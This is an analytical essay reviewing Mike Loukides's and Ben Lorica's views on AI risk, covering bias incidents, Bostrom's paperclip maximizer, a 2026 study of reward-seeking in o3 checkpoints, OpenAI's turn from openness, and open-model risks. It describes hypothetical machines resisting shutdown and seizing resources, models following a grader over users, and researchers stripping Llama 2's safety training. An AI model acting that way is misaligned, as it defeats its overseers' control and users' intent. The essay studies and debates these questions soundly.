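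Loukides described the consequences in May 2026 in O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, using Margaret Storey's term "cognitive debt" for developers' loss of understanding of how their own software fits together. Agents can produce working code that nobody quite understands, and eventually the code becomes so tangled that nobody can change it safely. Tired developers are especially likely to accept whatever passes the tests. Loukides thought agents still could not keep track of a project's structure over the long term, and wrote that doing so is "our job."

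*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, an article on the website of the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis, points out that programmers who work without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can do anything useful with it. With AI, they can approve a change without understanding it once it has passed its automated tests.

Some programmers have deliberately stopped checking AI-written code. O'Reilly's *Software Craftsmanship in the Age of AI* quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who says of code, "You don't freaking look at it." But Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes Annie Vella's study of 158 professional software engineers, in which she found that their work was shifting from creating software to verifying it. Vella calls the new work "supervisory engineering", which means directing the AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting its mistakes.

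The assistant model still fits these engineers, although they now make far fewer of the individual decisions. It is hard to see how it fits Yegge, who can still overrule the agent but has given up the usual way of finding out when to do so. Loukides and Tim O'Reilly would not go that far, at least where money is involved. In O'Reilly's December article, they advised keeping a person involved in high-stakes actions and not letting an agent handle money unless someone can trace why it acted as it did.

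## Tay, OpenAI and the fear of superintelligence

Keeping people in charge of decisions works only while they can overrule the machine. A superintelligence might prevent that, but Loukides and Lorica found it hard to say how one would differ from a general intelligence. They considered and rejected creativity as the dividing line. Go experts had called some of AlphaGo's moves creative, yet the program had arrived at them in the same way as all its other moves. Loukides and Lorica found it easier to think of superintelligence as a matter of scale.

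Loukides and Lorica thought general intelligence might be much slower than human thought and hard to speed up, in which case it "might not be all that interesting." Or engineers might speed it up with better hardware, moving from chips with a thousand cores to systems with trillions, and then its rise would be "very steep and very fast."

This leaves out many possibilities in between. A general intelligence that never got faster than a person would still matter enormously if a company could run a million copies of it cheaply. Loukides and Lorica also left out the best-known argument for a rapid rise. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine good at designing machines could build a better one, which could then build one better still. Developers now take this possibility seriously. HASTAC's *AI Is Not Neutral* (2026), a post on an academic network, quotes a Wall Street Journal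 report of 4 June that Anthropic had urged a global pause in AI development because models were close to being able to improve without human intervention.

### Fear of machines as fear of people

Loukides and Lorica thought most people who fear superintelligence are picturing human nature at its worst, with unlimited power, rather than an alien mind. "We imagine an unbeatable Hitler or Stalin, whose thoughts we do comprehend," they wrote.

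Loukides had been working towards this since his 2014 reply to Musk, published by O'Reilly Media. In that reply, he worried about people who trust a GPS too much and about personnel departments whose résumé-screening programs reject good candidates. He ended with Goethe's *Faust*, in which the demon tries to make Faust complacent but only drives him to strive harder. Loukides thought that AI would be well worth summoning if it drove us to strive harder too.

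His 2015 article for O'Reilly Media was blunter. He argued that a face-recognition program does nothing important until somebody connects it to a system that acts, such as an armed drone. If a robot ever decided to destroy humanity, he thought, a human would almost certainly have made that decision possible. He concluded that AI would never do "anything significant apart from human volition." But he conceded that people might create something dangerous without knowing what they were creating, which is hard to reconcile with blaming human volition.

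### Tay and Google Photos

The essay cites two embarrassing incidents as evidence that machines take their faults from us. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter, and within a day it was posting racist messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and the bot began tweeting about drugs.

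Loukides and Lorica called Tay a "too-perfect example" of a bot that learned bigotry from the people it talked to. The example is weaker than they thought. The technology news site Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, and that this produced some of the hateful tweets. Repeating text requires no learning, and Microsoft could have removed the feature before the launch.

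The other case fits better. Google launched its Photos app in May 2015, and the app soon labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as "gorillas". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, telling Alciné, "This is 100% not OK." Loukides and Lorica blamed poor testing and a shortage of properly tagged pictures of Black people. Two former Google employees gave the same explanation in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023).

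Loukides and Lorica proposed choosing and tagging training data more carefully, filtering the answers and auditing the algorithms. They wrote of the work on data and filters, "None of this is terribly difficult; it just has to be done." They expected it to be harder to get people to agree that racism is wrong.

Filtering was easy. Google stopped its software from labelling anything a gorilla, and the block was still there eight years later. When The New York Times tested the app with 44 images, it found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm." Google may well have been able to tell apes from people by then. Given a photo of a gorilla, its Lens tool returned other photos of gorillas, though it would not name the animal. But nobody could promise that the mistake would never happen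 again, and with billions of users, even a very rare mistake will affect someone.

Collecting better data also caused trouble. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces for a phone's face-recognition feature, and its contractors reportedly sought out homeless people to scan. Testing has worked better. During internal trials, Google found that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and it quickly fixed the problem before releasing the feature to customers.

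Bias in hiring software is hard to remove. In O'Reilly's *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* (2024), Laura Baldwin, the company's president, and Loukides cite Amazon's experimental recruiting program as a warning. The program had learned from past résumés, mostly men's, to mark down any that contained the word "women's". Engineers corrected that but couldn't be sure the program didn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon dropped the program.

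Audits are also difficult because an auditor needs to know what counts as fair. Later in 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that two reasonable standards usually conflict. Suppose scores are used to predict reoffending, and one group reoffends more often than another. Unless the predictions are perfect, the scores cannot both indicate the same risk for each group and be wrong equally often for each. Better engineering won't remove the need to choose between the standards.

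Loukides changed his mind about part of the remedy. In O'Reilly's *Pause AI?* (May 2023), he wrote that "purging training data of bias" would not work, because the cleaned data would no longer describe any real world. He now wanted developers to train systems to decide fairly despite biased data, and to publish enough about the data and design for outsiders to check the results.

Tay's problem did not go away. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). The company blamed an update that had told Grok not to worry about offending people and made it echo users' posts. This supports the essay's claim that people are the source of such behaviour. It also suggests that the essay's phrase "it just has to be done" underestimates how often somebody will reverse the work.

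### Goals that nobody intended

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a different danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, a very capable machine has the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it would make fewer paper clips if they did, and a reason to turn everything within reach, including us, into more of them. It would do this without hating anyone. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* argues that such a system could be designed "competently and without malice" and still destroy humanity.

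Limiting the number of paper clips does not obviously help. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a version of Bostrom's thought experiment in which the goal is exactly one million paper clips. Bostrom worried that the machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep gathering resources to check. Resources, survival and power are useful for almost any goal, so researchers expect systems with very different goals to seek them, a tendency they call instrumental convergence.

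The Hitler-or-Stalin argument doesn't address this, because Bostrom's machine doesn't resemble a dictator. Loukides's remark about human volition applies a little better, since people would have built the machine and given it its goal, but that is true of every machine. The remark is reassuring only if it means that nothing terrible will happen unless somebody wants it or is too prejudiced or careless to prevent it. Bostrom's example is meant to show that decent and competent people could still get the goal wrong.

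Loukides took up the example in *Maximizing paper clips* (2019). Following Tim O'Reilly and the novelist Charlie Stross, he argued that corporations are already paper clip maximizers, because they pursue a higher share price regardless of the harm to people or the planet. He argued that the real danger comes when the system works properly, because it is "maximizing the wrong function." He was frustrated that people preferred to discuss a hypothetical machine, and thought that bringing present systems under control was the only way to learn to control future ones.

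Loukides concedes more to Bostrom here than he seems to have noticed. If a company can do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen target, even when nobody in it wants the harm, then so can a machine. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, and Loukides has a reasonable case there, because heating the planet is a present problem. His claim that the tools will carry over is weaker. Governments can fine companies, which act at human speed and through employees who can refuse or tell a newspaper. A very capable machine might not be subject to any of these constraints.

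By 2023 Loukides had moved back towards dismissing the paper clip example. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In his reply, published by O'Reilly, Loukides said he could not imagine any "intelligent" system deciding that turning the world into paper clips was a good idea. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. A chess program, for example, can play superbly without considering whether winning is worthwhile. Loukides means something closer to wisdom, so his disagreement with Bostrom is partly about the meaning of "intelligence", which he and Lorica had declined to define.

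He also objected that a pause would only help bad actors catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* answers that six months is too short for them to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. Loukides thought a six-month pause would be a "weak and ineffective" measure if the dangers were real. His *Fearing the Wrong Thing* (July 2023) addresses a different fear, that programmers would lose their jobs. He estimated that programmers spend about a fifth of their time writing code, so a tool that halved that work would save them only a tenth of their week.

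There is now evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers did not choose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) start from a well-known case in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. They wanted to know whether language models similarly learn to satisfy whatever grades them during training rather than do what users and developers want.

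The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that even a model that adopts a programming style after learning that the grader rewards it may assume that the user likes it too. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run and trained them on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They then counted how often the models followed each. Later versions followed the grader more often.

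So ordinary training strengthened a tendency that nobody had asked for, which is the first step in Bostrom's argument. The experiment gives no evidence for the later steps, in which a machine resists being switched off or seizes resources. The run also left out safety training, so we can't infer from the results how often the o3 that OpenAI released behaves this way. The results hold even if Loukides is right that a machine can't want anything, because the researchers measured only how the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs.

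### Open research and the thorium example

Loukides and Lorica's main practical proposal was to do AI research in public. They argued that armies and intelligence services would work on AI in secret anyway, and that without public research to match that work, everyone else would be at their mercy. They added that a technology's origins often determine its uses, so if only the military developed AI, we would get excellent targeting drones and might never get robotic nurses' aides.

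Their example was nuclear power. They wrote that thorium reactors "were never built" because the defense department controlled the research and such reactors don't help anyone make bombs. Thorium reactors had in fact been built. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania ran on a core of thorium and uranium-233 from 1977 to 1982, and finished with slightly more usable fuel than it started with. Power reactors in Colorado and West Germany also used thorium. Loukides had been more careful in 2014, when he wrote that such reactors "were abandoned".

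The explanation is doubtful as well. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran American nuclear research from 1947, although much of its work was on weapons. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction until a reactor has turned it into uranium-233, which the United States used in a bomb test in 1955. Uranium also proved plentiful, so power companies had little reason to pay for an unfamiliar fuel. The ordinary water-cooled reactor would have been a better example for Loukides and Lorica, because it owes much of its early lead to the navy's submarine programme.

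Even then, a technology's origins don't determine much about how it is later used. The US military built GPS, which became the essay's favourite example of a technology that serves ordinary people. The thorium story is also in tension with the essay's remark that no technology has gone uninvented because people decided against it. If officials could sideline a whole type of reactor for lack of military value, then institutions can influence which technologies are developed, and perhaps they could do so out of caution too.

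### OpenAI then and now

Loukides and Lorica's model of public research was OpenAI, which was six months old. They quoted its founding promise to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and understood its plan as advancing research in public so that closed laboratories could not get ahead. They had some reason to think so, because OpenAI's founding announcement said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In private, its leaders were less committed to openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that not sharing the science was fine.

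That is roughly what happened. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service, and in 2023 it published a report on GPT-4 but withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety. It reorganised in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated mission against profit. A nonprofit foundation kept control of the board and held about a quarter of the shares. In August 2025 OpenAI did release two models that anyone can download, but it keeps its strongest ones to itself.

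By 2024 Loukides saw OpenAI as one of the closed laboratories. In *The OpenAI Endgame*, Loukides (2024) predicted that the company would settle the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, and that the settlement would push the price of training data to around a billion dollars. He expected that only the largest companies could pay, and that smaller ones such as Anthropic would drop out, along with every open model. That forecast now looks wrong. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and continued to grow. The Qwen model that Loukides ran on his laptop that summer was an open model, the kind he had feared would disappear.

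He also defended open models against the charge that they are dangerous. He argued that people would build hostile applications in secret anyway, and that open models give everyone else "a chance to see what is going on behind those locked doors" and to prepare defences.

But publishing a model also gives it to potential attackers, and nobody can take it back. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 models for less than $200. Bostrom made a different objection in 2017, that if every laboratory shares its discoveries, the leader's lead will be too small for it to slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. Loukides's reply works best where defenders can act quickly on what they learn, for example by repairing a software flaw. It works much less well for biological weapons, because making a vaccine takes far longer than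 reading instructions for making a weapon.

Outsiders can also examine a company's private AI research without the company making it public. Most of the researchers who tested o3 for reward-seeking are from Apollo Research, an outside organisation, and OpenAI gave them access to unreleased versions of the model. Loukides would presumably object that a company that grants such access can also refuse it.
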